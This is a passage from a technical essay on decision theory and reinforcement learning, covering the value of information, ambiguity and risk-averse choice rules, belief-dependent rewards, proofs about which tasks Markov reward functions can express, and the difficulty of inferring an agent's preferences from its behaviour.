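Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a variant that could serve as a harder test. An adviser who knows about hydrology, but not where the miners are, sees that water will reach shaft A with more force. If both shafts stay open, the water will bring down a clay wall that seals A and floods B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. If they block B, all the water will go into A. Blocking A now saves nine miners wherever they are, while each of the other actions saves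 all ten or none. An agent that counts survivors should therefore block A, even though it still doesn't know where the miners are. The rule "Leave the shafts open unless you know where the miners are" also fits the original two choices, but here it wrongly predicts that the agent will leave both shafts open.

The same utility function puts a price on information. With the location known, the agent can expect to save ten, and without it nine, so learning the location is worth one miner:

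value of information = E[best utility with the answer] − best E[utility without it] = 10 − 9 = 1.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) credits Ronald Howard with formalising this idea in decision analysis. It also applies to unreliable information. If an informant names the right shaft with probability q, acting on the tip saves 10q miners on average. An informant who is right 95% of the time therefore saves an average of half a miner more than the 9 saved by leaving both shafts open. One who is right 85% of the time adds nothing, because the agent would leave both shafts open whatever the informant said.

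Free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility and can ignore what it hears, though it may well have no value. If the rescuers had no sandbags, they would gain nothing by learning where the miners were, unless they cared about knowing it for its own sake.

### A hedge that no single probability explains

Some hedging conflicts with expected utility. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and an agent knows only that the chance of drawing black is between 0.25 and 0.75. It can bet on either colour to win a prize. A bet's value here is the known chance of winning the same prize that the agent finds equally good, so its attitude to money doesn't matter. For example, a bet is worth 0.25 if the agent finds it as good as a ticket with a known 25% chance of winning. If the prize has utility 1 and no prize has utility 0, an option's expected utility is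 its probability of winning.

A cautious agent values the bet on black and the bet on red at 0.25 each. It can also choose an even mixture of the two, in which someone draws a ball and then flips a fair coin to decide which colour wins. The chance of winning is one half whatever the colour of the ball, so the agent values the mixture at 0.5 and prefers it to either bet.

No single probability of black can produce this preference. If that probability is p, the bet on black is worth p and the bet on red is worth 1 − p. The mixture is worth

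½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, one of them must be at least ½, so one of the bets is at least as good as the mixture. Changing the utility of the prize cannot make the mixture better than both bets, because an average is never greater than the larger of the two numbers. The cautious agent violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two equally good bets should make no difference.

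An expected-utility maximiser could make the same choices if it believed that its bet affected the urn. It might suspect that the urn's owner chooses the balls after hearing the bet, so that betting on either colour lowers the chance of drawing that colour to 0.25. The later coin flip would protect it from this trick. An experimenter could distinguish suspicion from caution by sealing the urn and then letting the agent choose a colour in secret. A suspicious agent that trusted the seal would no longer have a reason to prefer the mixture to both bets, while a cautious agent still would.

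### The worst-case rule

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe the cautious agent with a utility function u and a whole set C of probability distributions. The agent works out an option's expected utility under each distribution in the set and takes the lowest:

J(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C.

For the urn, C contains every probability of black from 0.25 to 0.75. A bet on black and a bet on red each have a worst-case value of 0.25. The mixture has a value of 0.5 under every distribution, so its worst-case value is 0.5. If C contained only one distribution, the rule would be ordinary expected utility.

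Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Two of these, a complete and transitive ordering and a form of continuity, carry over from expected utility. Monotonicity requires that an option at least as good as another in every state be at least as good overall. Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion replace full independence. Certainty-independence requires a preference between two options to survive mixing only when both are mixed with something that has the same value in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

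The agent prefers a plain ticket with a 30% chance of winning to the bet on black, which is worth 0.25. Mixing each evenly with a plain 60% ticket gives values of 0.45 and 0.425, so the agent still prefers the first option, as certainty-independence requires. Mixing each evenly with the bet on red instead gives 0.275 and 0.5, which reverses the preference. This happens because the bet on red does well when the bet on black does badly, while the plain ticket has no such bad case to offset.

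This agent still has a fixed utility function, unique up to scale and zero point. The set of probabilities is also unique, provided the agent is not indifferent between all options. However, the agent does not average its utilities using a single probability distribution, so having a utility function does not imply that it maximises expected utility.

The miners problem cannot distinguish the two rules, because the worst case for blocking either shaft is that nobody survives. A better test would give the rescuers evidence that puts the chance that the miners are in shaft A between 0.85 and 0.97. Under the worst-case rule, they would value blocking A at 8.5 expected survivors and leave both shafts open. If they instead used the midpoint, 0.91, as a single probability, they would value blocking A at 9.1 and block it.

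A common objection to all such rules concerns choices made over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) cites a 1988 proof by Hammond that agents who do not maximise expected utility are either inconsistent over time or influenced by something other than consequences. In the urn case, suppose the coin is flipped before the draw, and the agent may then swap its bet for a plain 40% ticket. Before the flip, it plans to refuse, because keeping the bet however the coin lands gives it an overall chance of 0.5. After the flip, it holds a bet on one known colour, which it values at 0.25, so it makes the swap. It does this whichever way the coin lands, and so ends up with a chance of 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it had planned on.

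Such an agent would pay to avoid seeing the coin, although free information never harms an expected-utility maximiser. It could instead stick to its plan, but it would then give weight to how the coin might have landed, which no longer affects what can happen. Defenders of rival rules either argue that their rule avoids the problem or accept this behaviour as reasonable. Both responses concern what a rational agent should do, and a trained system may never have faced such a choice.

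### Giving extra weight to risk

Caution can conflict with expected utility even when every probability is known. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, expected utility theory gives an agent only two internal attitudes, its degrees of belief and its utilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a third, represented by a risk function r, which determines how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble that yields a high utility h with probability p and a low utility l otherwise,

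value = l + r(p) × (h − l).

Here r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, the agent gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. With more than two outcomes, the rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next best, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

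The rule can accommodate the common choices in the Allais paradox. One example uses the risk function r(p) = p/(2 − p) and assigns utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1 to $0, $1 million and $5 million. A certain $1 million is then worth 0.85, more than a 90% chance of $5 million, which is worth about 0.82. A 45% chance of $5 million is worth about 0.290, more than a 50% chance of $1 million, which is worth about 0.283.

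An ordinary utility function can also represent caution in a single choice. With the risk function above and utility equal to the number saved, the rescuers would block A only if they were more than about 94.7% sure that the miners were there. An expected-utility maximiser that valued nine survivors at 94.7% of the value of ten would have the same threshold. Turning down one gamble is therefore no evidence of a separate attitude to risk. The Allais pair is better evidence, because no utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million can account for both choices.

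Buchak claims that people may reasonably care about how the possible results of a gamble are spread out, and not only about their average. An agent could also apply a rule that takes this spread into account to its whole return. Opponents can still redescribe the outcomes by adding something like regret or peace of mind. They can also use Hammond's argument, since the money pump with a switch exploits this pair of preferences. An older defence of expected utility holds that those who maximise it do better in the long run. This defence has less force for an agent facing one large gamble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such arguments have somewhat fallen out of favour.

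### Paying an agent for what it knows

The rescuers wanted to know where the miners were so that they could place the sandbags, but sometimes a designer wants an agent to gather information without specifying any use for it. For example, a surveillance system may have the task of tracking everyone's location, with no preference about where they are.

An ordinary reward on states and actions cannot directly pay for this, because the expected reward is linear in the agent's beliefs. For an agent with belief state b, the expected reward of action a is

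ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) × R(s, a).

Suppose a designer wants to give an agent a reward of 1 when it is certain that the miners are in shaft A, 1 when it is certain that they are in shaft B, and 0 when it has no idea which shaft they are in. The first two requirements make the reward 1 in both states. An agent that thinks the shafts equally likely then expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same reward as an agent that knows where the miners are.

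Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, give the example of a search for a hidden object. A searcher who has checked every place but one knows where the object is without having seen it, so a reward for seeing the object would miss the moment when the searcher found out. Adding the whole history to the state would solve this, at the cost of an enormous number of states. Their 2010 proposal was to let the reward depend on the belief state itself. One of their examples is

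ρ(b) = log₂ n + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where n is the number of possible states. This is the amount by which the agent's uncertainty, measured by entropy, falls short of its maximum. With two shafts the reward is 0 for an even belief, 0.19 for a belief of 0.75 in one of them, 0.53 for a belief of 0.9, and 1 for certainty.

This reward is convex, so its graph curves upwards towards certainty at either end. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value of acting well from each belief is then convex too. Existing planning algorithms can handle such a problem with small changes if they approximate the reward curve with tangent lines.

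Araya-López and colleagues also consider the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should reward only the use of information. They answer that designers sometimes separate looking for information from using it. For example, someone who sends a robot to explore an area may not know what it will find, and so cannot say in advance how a discovery will be useful.

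Others reply that an ordinary reward, which depends only on the state and the action, is enough if the agent has an extra action that reports which state it thinks it is in. A correct report earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the agent gives probability b to shaft A, the expected reward of each report is a straight line in b. But the agent uses its beliefs to choose the better report, so its expected reward is max(b, 1 − b), a V-shaped function that rises from 0.5 under ignorance to 1 under certainty.

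*Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) takes this design from Spaan and colleagues and proves that it works for any belief reward that equals the highest of a finite set of straight lines at each belief. The proof gives the agent one possible report for each line. The reward for making that report in a given state is the line's height where the agent is certain of that state. Any policy for the original problem then has the same value in the new one, provided the agent always makes its best report. With two states, for example, two lines can roughly approximate negative entropy (in natural logarithms) by touching its curve at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7. The corresponding reports have rewards of about −0.35 when right and about −1.2 when wrong.

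Entropy is a smooth curve, so no finite number of lines matches it exactly. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far the simple right-or-wrong reward can differ from negative entropy after a constant is added to align the two. For n states, the gap is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1. With two states, this is about 0.31, while entropy ranges only from 0 to 0.69, so the approximation is fairly rough.

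This roughness can change what an agent does. Suppose it believes with probability 0.7 that the miners are in A, and a further clue would move this to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The clue reduces entropy on average, so an agent rewarded for low entropy would give up some other reward to get it. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the clue has no value because the agent would name shaft A either way. But the report design has a practical advantage, because it can be used to train an agent without calculating belief states. Satsangi and colleagues used it this way to train a neural network to choose which sensors to use for tracking people in a shopping mall.

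The reply has three limits. First, scoring a report requires knowing the true state, and Satsangi and colleagues assume that labelled examples are available during training. Second, adding reports changes the task, so the result does not show that a reward on the original states and actions would have been enough. Third, the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so a choice of reports can never make an agent prefer ignorance. A judge, for instance, may prefer not to learn about a defendant's earlier convictions, even when the information is free. To represent that preference directly, a reward has to depend on what the judge believes, or on a state that includes what the judge has heard.

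Levine contrasts agents that value information only as a means with agents whose objective includes learning itself. If the sandbags were taken away, only the second kind of agent would still give something up to find out where the miners were. When the information might be useful later, the two kinds are harder to tell apart, because a bonus for learning can substitute for planning far ahead. Cooper and Velasquez gave their agent such a bonus, taken from a theory based on expected free energy, and found that it matched or outperformed planners that looked the same number of steps ahead using task reward alone. In one environment, where the penalty for a wrong answer was only as large as the reward for a right one, their agent gathered more information than the task justified.

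## Proofs about which tasks a reward function can express

An ordinary reward function, defined on states and actions, cannot directly reward an agent for being certain where the miners are, and there are other tasks it cannot express. This matters because reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, assumes that designers can turn what they want into rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives.

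John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, anyone who could build an agent that maximises any reward would have built AI by this definition. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the stronger claim that reward is enough, meaning that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A task that no reward function can express is a problem for the reward hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about the claim that reward is enough, because that claim concerns where abilities come from.

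### What counts as a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate two steps that people often conflate. A designer first decides what she wants a learning agent to do, then writes a reward function for the agent to maximise. Whether a reward function can capture the task depends on what kind of task it is. She may have in mind one best policy, a set of acceptable policies, or an ordering of all policies from best to worst. She may also want to rank trajectories, for example "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that the subgoal in under twenty".

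These choices differ even in a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy, but Bob can't tell from it whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think the full ordering matters most in practice, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

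If a task is just one policy, the reward hypothesis is almost trivially true. For any deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, we can define a reward function that gives 0 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. Following the policy then earns a total of 0, the highest possible. This is the twitching creature's utility function in Markov form, and it is just as uninformative. A trained network that chooses deterministically from the current state therefore always has a reward function that fits it. This establishes the fit claim for such a network, but not the prediction claim or the mechanism claim.

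Even here there are two exceptions, where no reward function can make a policy the only optimal one. The first involves states the agent never reaches. Suppose an agent starts in the left-hand of two states and its policy keeps it there. Another policy that differs only in the right-hand state produces the same behaviour, so it earns the same return from the start state. Bowling and colleagues regard this as a fault in the task, since Alice is asking for a preference between two identical courses of events. The second exception involves random policies. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, each move must be equally good, so always playing rock is optimal too.

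### Choosing differently in two states

Sets of acceptable policies are harder to express with a reward function. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red and a green button. The agent starts in the left room, and either button sends it to the other room. Alice wants it to press a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which colour it presses in which room. She therefore accepts two of the four possible policies and rejects the two that press the same colour in both rooms.

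Let a Markov reward function pay x for a button in the left room and y for one in the right room, with a subscript for the colour. The agent is on the left at the first, third and fifth steps and so on, so rewards there have a total weight of L = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and rewards on the right have a total weight of M = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …

| Left room | Right room | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| red | green | L·x(red) + M·y(green) |
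| green | red | L·x(green) + M·y(red) |
| red | red | L·x(red) + M·y(red) |
| green | green | L·x(green) + M·y(green) |

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, because each pair contains all four terms once. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V. The values of the other two must then sum to 2V, and neither can exceed V, so each equals V. Every reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. The equal sums also mean that no reward can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable policies differ in value.

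The reward for pressing green on the right cannot depend on what the agent pressed on the left. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the effects of the buttons does not remove this limit. The same limit prevents a reward function from expressing the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid.

Some tasks become expressible if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the unacceptable ones, not equally good. If Alice objects only to pressing green in both rooms, no reward makes the other three policies equally good without making that one equally good too. But a reward of 1 for every red button makes all three better than the one she objects to. With γ = 0.9, pressing red in both rooms has a value of 10, the mixed policies have values of 5.26 and 4.74, and pressing green in both has a value of 0. However, an agent that maximises this reward perfectly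 will always press red, so it will not show the indifference between the three that Alice may have had in mind.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a reward function can express a task. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the method only needs to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

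They ran this method on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, sampling 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that expressed them, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The two-room example is therefore not a rare exception. But the theorem proves only that some environments contain inexpressible tasks. Abel and Ho informally restate it as covering every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can express every set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for any other.

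### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact condition under which a Markov reward represents a preference. The preferences they study are over lotteries on histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's.

When such preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u on histories represents them. The change in u at each step can then serve as the agent's reward, but computing it can require the complete history. A fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone.

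Write t for a single step and t·A for taking that step and then facing the lottery A. Expressed in utilities, the axiom requires each step to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the difference between them, by the same factor for every pair, but cannot reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with γ(t) = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides between two histories, say a splendid holiday and a dull weekend, and one of them has to begin with an hour in a waiting room. The agent must be indifferent about which one, because the chance of waiting is 50% either way and, with γ = 1, delaying something good doesn't matter. An agent that prefers to put the wait before the dull weekend violates the axiom for γ = 1, but may satisfy it with a smaller γ.

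The proof that this is enough is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the single step t. If A is a history h and B is the empty history, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Applying this to each step of h in turn gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, every preference that comes from such a sum satisfies the five axioms. The theorem has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. The rewards and discounts can also be calculated from the preferences. For example, if one piece of cheese is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the discount after a piece of cheese is 0.9.

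The task with the buttons violates the fifth axiom. Green on the right is better than red if the left button was red, but worse if the left button was green. The difference in utility between green and red on the right would therefore have to change sign depending on the first step, but the first step can only multiply that difference by a γ that is never negative.

Alice can remove the problem by enlarging the state. She replaces the right room with two states, "right room after red" and "right room after green", and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies now have a discounted return of 4.74 and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0. The agent does not have to see the extra information, because in Bowling and colleagues' framework the reward can come from a designer who observes more than the agent does. Temporal logic and programs that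 compute rewards can supply this kind of memory more compactly.

How well this defends the reward hypothesis depends on how much Alice may add to the state. If the state may contain the whole history, every preference that satisfies the first four axioms has a Markov reward, much as a log file in the final state made every policy optimal in Wentworth and Lorell's setting. But then the agent never meets the same state twice, so it cannot learn from repetition. Twenty button presses already have more than a million possible sequences, whereas remembering a single press adds only one state. The hypothesis is therefore useful for tasks whose relevant past fits into a small memory.

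The theorem also does not establish whether any actual person or machine satisfies the axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond to psychological evidence that people choose inconsistently by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis as a claim about what designers can ask for, but it is less useful to an observer trying to describe a trained agent, because the observer has only the agent's behaviour to go on.

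### Several objectives at once

Bowling and colleagues imagine a designer who wants an autonomous taxi to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate give each objective its own reward function and ask when a single reward function would rank all policies in the same order as the designer's rule for combining them. The states, the actions, their effects and the discount factor all stay the same. They prove that if any single reward does this, then a weighted sum does too:

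R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a),

with constant weights. A rule that does not amount to fixed weights has no Markov reward.

One such rule scores a policy by its lowest expected return on any objective. Suppose that at every step the taxi can earn either 1 point for safety or 1 point for punctuality, with γ = 0.9. Always choosing safety gives expected returns of 10 and 0, always choosing punctuality gives 0 and 10, and flipping a coin at each step gives 5 and 5. This rule scores the policies 0, 0 and 5, so the coin is best. A weighted sum scores them 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂. The coin's score is then the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. In the urn example, the same arithmetic showed that no single probability explains the cautious bettor's preference for a mixture.

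The "safety first" rule, which considers punctuality only between equally safe policies, fails more narrowly. Policies can take a dangerous action with a tiny probability, so however large a weight the designer puts on safety, some policy will usually gain enough punctuality from a slight loss of safety to get a higher weighted sum. Skalse and Abate prove that no weights reproduce the whole ordering, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree. In a finite environment, though, a large enough weight on safety gives the same best policies as the rule. A designer could therefore use such a weight if they expect training to find the optimum, but they have more reason to worry if they expect it to stop short.

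An objective with a constraint can violate the axioms. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible, provided that its battery does not run down on average. Policy A earns 1 and leaves the battery's charge unchanged. Policy B earns 3 but drains the battery by 1, which breaks the constraint, so A is preferred. Policy C earns nothing and charges the battery by 1. An even mixture of A and C earns 0.5, and an even mixture of B and C earns 1.5. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the one with B is preferred, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constrained objective violates continuity.

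These results don't make such tasks impossible to learn. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for several of them, including tasks with safety-first rules or constraints. These algorithms keep the rewards separate instead of adding them up. Sutton's hypothesis is about a single number, while an agent trained this way has a list of rewards and a rule for combining them. Whether it has "a reward function" depends on whether that list and rule together count as one.

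### Why rewards cannot make an agent cautious

A designer might reasonably prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected return would take the gamble, because its expected return is 5.5. Expected utility theory usually handles such preferences with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. The square root, for instance, gives the sure 5 a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of only 1.66. Skalse and Abate ask whether there is a second Markov reward function whose return always equals the chosen function of the original return.

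A reward function can express this square-root utility for a single choice if the designer gives a reward of √5 at the end of the safe path and √11 at the end of the lucky one. The difficulty arises when payoffs accumulate, because the square roots no longer add up correctly. Two payoffs of 5 total 10, which should have a utility of √10, or about 3.16, but giving a reward of √5 twice yields about 4.47.

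Skalse and Abate prove that the difficulty is general. Suppose the discount factor is at least 0.5, and two Markov reward functions put all trajectories in the same order. Then their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b above 0.

Only linear rescalings of the return are possible, and those leave the attitude to risk unchanged.

Two reward functions that order all trajectories the same way must also agree on ties, and this restricts how their rewards can differ. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the first reward function assigns 0, ½ and 1 to three steps. Repeating the ½ step forever gives a return of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Taking the 1 step once and the 0 step ever after also gives 1. If the second reward function assigns p, q and s to the same steps, the first trajectory returns 2q and the other returns s + p. These must be equal, so q must lie exactly halfway between p and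 s. For any discount factor of 0.5 or more, each intermediate step has a similar tie, because some sequence of best and worst steps matches the return from repeating it. That tie fixes where the step's reward lies between the worst and best rewards.

Both conditions matter. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its exact condition on the discount, but it needs some condition of that kind. With γ = 0.1, all later rewards together count for so little that the first difference between two trajectories decides their order. If one reward function assigns 0, 0.5 and 1 to three steps and another assigns 0, 0.6 and 1 to the same steps, they then order all trajectories alike, although neither is a linear rescaling of the other. This exception matters little in practice, since designers typically set the discount factor at 0.9 or more.

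The condition about all trajectories is more open to dispute, because it includes sequences of steps that the environment makes impossible. If the environment is a tree, in which every path leads to its own end point, a designer can express any attitude to risk by choosing the number attached to each end point. Skalse and Abate accept this but reply that the designer would need a detailed map of the environment, and that the reward would not have the same effect elsewhere. This reply is convincing for a designer who is about to train an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, but less so for an observer who only wants to describe an agent in surroundings they both know.

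A simpler obstacle underlying the theorem is that a cautious agent may need to know how much it has already earned. If an agent with square-root utility has earned nothing, it should take the sure 5 over the gamble. If it has already earned 100, the sure option has a utility of √105, about 10.25, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 10.27, so it should gamble. But the state may be the same in both cases. Every Markov reward has at least one optimal policy that ignores the past, so no such reward can require the agent to act differently in the two cases.

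Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the objective subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but only an agent that remembers the first number can follow it.

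### The exponential exception

Koenig and Simmons (1993) had already shown, in *Utility-Based Planning*, how to turn some risk-sensitive problems with exponential utility functions into ordinary ones. An example of such a function is u(C) = gᶜ, where C is the undiscounted total and g is a constant that sets the attitude to risk. Exponentials turn addition into multiplication, so whatever the agent has already earned multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor. This doesn't change which option is best, so the agent doesn't need to remember what it has earned.

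One of their examples is a robot that rearranges and paints blocks. Moving a block takes a minute and costs 1. The block lands where the robot wants it with probability 0.1 and falls on the table with probability 0.9. For a risk-seeking robot with g = 2, a cost of 1 halves the utility of whatever follows. The transformation removes the cost, halves both probabilities to 0.05 and 0.45, and sends the robot to a new dead-end state worth 0 with the remaining probability of 0.5. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a plan that always takes six minutes now succeeds with probability 1/64, which equals its utility in the original problem. Any planner that maximises the chance of success in the transformed problem will therefore find the best risk-seeking plan.

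A robot's attitude to risk can change which plan it chooses. Painting two blocks always takes six minutes. Another plan relies on the unreliable gripper and takes 21 minutes on average, but can take as little as three. A risk-neutral robot paints, and a sufficiently risk-seeking one uses the gripper.

Koenig and Simmons's result is compatible with that of Skalse and Abate, who list exponential utility among the functions that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate change only the reward, while Koenig and Simmons also change the probabilities of the next state and add a dead-end state. The robot enters the dead end with a probability that depends on the cost of the step, which has the effect of a discount that varies from step to step. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows only one constant discount.

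Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows the discount to vary, and exponential caution satisfies its conditions. Suppose all payments are positive and u(C) = 1 − g^C, with g = 0.9. A step that pays c then has a reward of 1 − g^c and a discount of g^c. The sure 5 is worth 0.41 and the even chance of 11 is worth 0.34, so the agent takes the sure 5. Whether a Markov reward can express this kind of caution therefore depends on whether the discount counts as part of the reward.

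### Adding the running total to the state

Other attitudes to risk do require the agent to keep track of its earnings. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number called the stock to the state. Without discounting, it is simply an initial amount plus everything earned so far. With discounting, the update is

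new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ,

which keeps past earnings on the same scale as future ones.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to maximise the expected value of f(total) for some function f. Without discounting, the new reward for each step is f(new stock) − f(old stock). These differences add up to the final value of f minus its starting value. With square-root utility, the first payment of 5 earns 2.24 and the second earns 0.93, for a total of 3.16 after rounding, which the simple scheme missed. This works for practically any f in tasks of limited length without discounting. Skalse and Abate's theorem still holds, because the reward now depends on a larger state.

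Discounting narrows the choice. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the reduction then works for functions that satisfy

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α below 1 and every c, and that never change faster than some fixed rate. One of these is f(c) = −|c|, which asks the agent to bring its return as close as possible to a target. They trained a single neural network to play the video game Pong in this way, and by changing the initial stock they could make it aim for different final scores. The same function describes an animal that eats until it reaches a set point and then stops. "More is better", applied to food, would not describe that.

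A discontinuous function can lead an agent to put off a reward forever. Suppose f is 1 for any positive return and 0 otherwise, and the agent can either collect a reward and finish or wait one more step. However long it has waited, it can wait once more and still get a positive return by collecting afterwards, so waiting never appears to lower f. An agent that reasons this way at every step never collects the reward and earns nothing.

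Even with the stock added to the state, rewards cannot express some goals, such as "any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable". Under this goal, a sure loss and a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss are equally bad, and both are worse than no loss. An expected utility, being an average, would have to rate the tiny risk almost the same as no loss. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on the enlarged state reproduces this goal, because it is not an expected utility. Their planning method, which tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, can still optimise it in undiscounted tasks of limited length. Abel and Ho, reviewing this work in 2026, treat the stock as one of many possible ways to connect rewards with preferences, most of them still unexplored.

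### Being able to return

Memory of the past does not help a reward function express a task about what the agent could do next. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent can follow it without ever going back, as long as returning remains possible. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

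An instruction to avoid states from which the agent cannot get back can be expressed as a Markov reward in any one known environment, because the designer can list those states and penalise entering them. But no single reward works in every environment. Suppose a mouse wants cheese behind a door but should never enter a room it cannot leave. In one house the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the mouse. The mouse can go in and stay with the cheese, which is better in the first house, or stay outside, which is better in the second. Each policy produces the same sequence of states and actions in both houses, so any given reward function assigns it the same return in both. The function therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both houses, and that ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

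Abel and colleagues also found that a task defined as a set of acceptable policies can have a reward function in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate argue that writing a separate reward for each environment is not good enough, because listing the dangerous states requires the knowledge of the environment that the agent was supposed to learn. If a simulator underestimates the chance of slipping from a risky state into an unsafe one, an agent trained only to avoid unsafe states may stay too close to them in the real world. Training it instead to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for the simulator's errors.

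They sketch a way to train such an agent without a map. While learning its main task, the agent also learns how well it could return to the start from each state. Their method multiplies the main reward by a number that falls to zero where return is impossible, so the effective reward changes as the agent learns more about its surroundings. They have not built this system, and they warn that an agent that spends most of its time where the main reward is high may learn too slowly which other states it can return from.

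## Formal tests of intention and their limits

Proofs about reward functions start with a task and establish whether some reward can express it. Someone observing a trained agent has the reverse problem of inferring from its behaviour what, if anything, it is trying to bring about. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for this, and each relies on assumptions that cannot be derived from the behaviour alone.

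### Wanting cheese and hating it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer who knows only the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

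Far too many pairs fit. Any reward function at all will do, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Three pairs are especially easy to build:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
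- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Each pair of a planner p and a reward function R also produces the same policy as the pair −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. A mouse that reaches the cheese in every maze may want cheese and be perfect at getting it, or hate cheese and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. It would make the same moves in either case, so watching it in more mazes would not show which is true.

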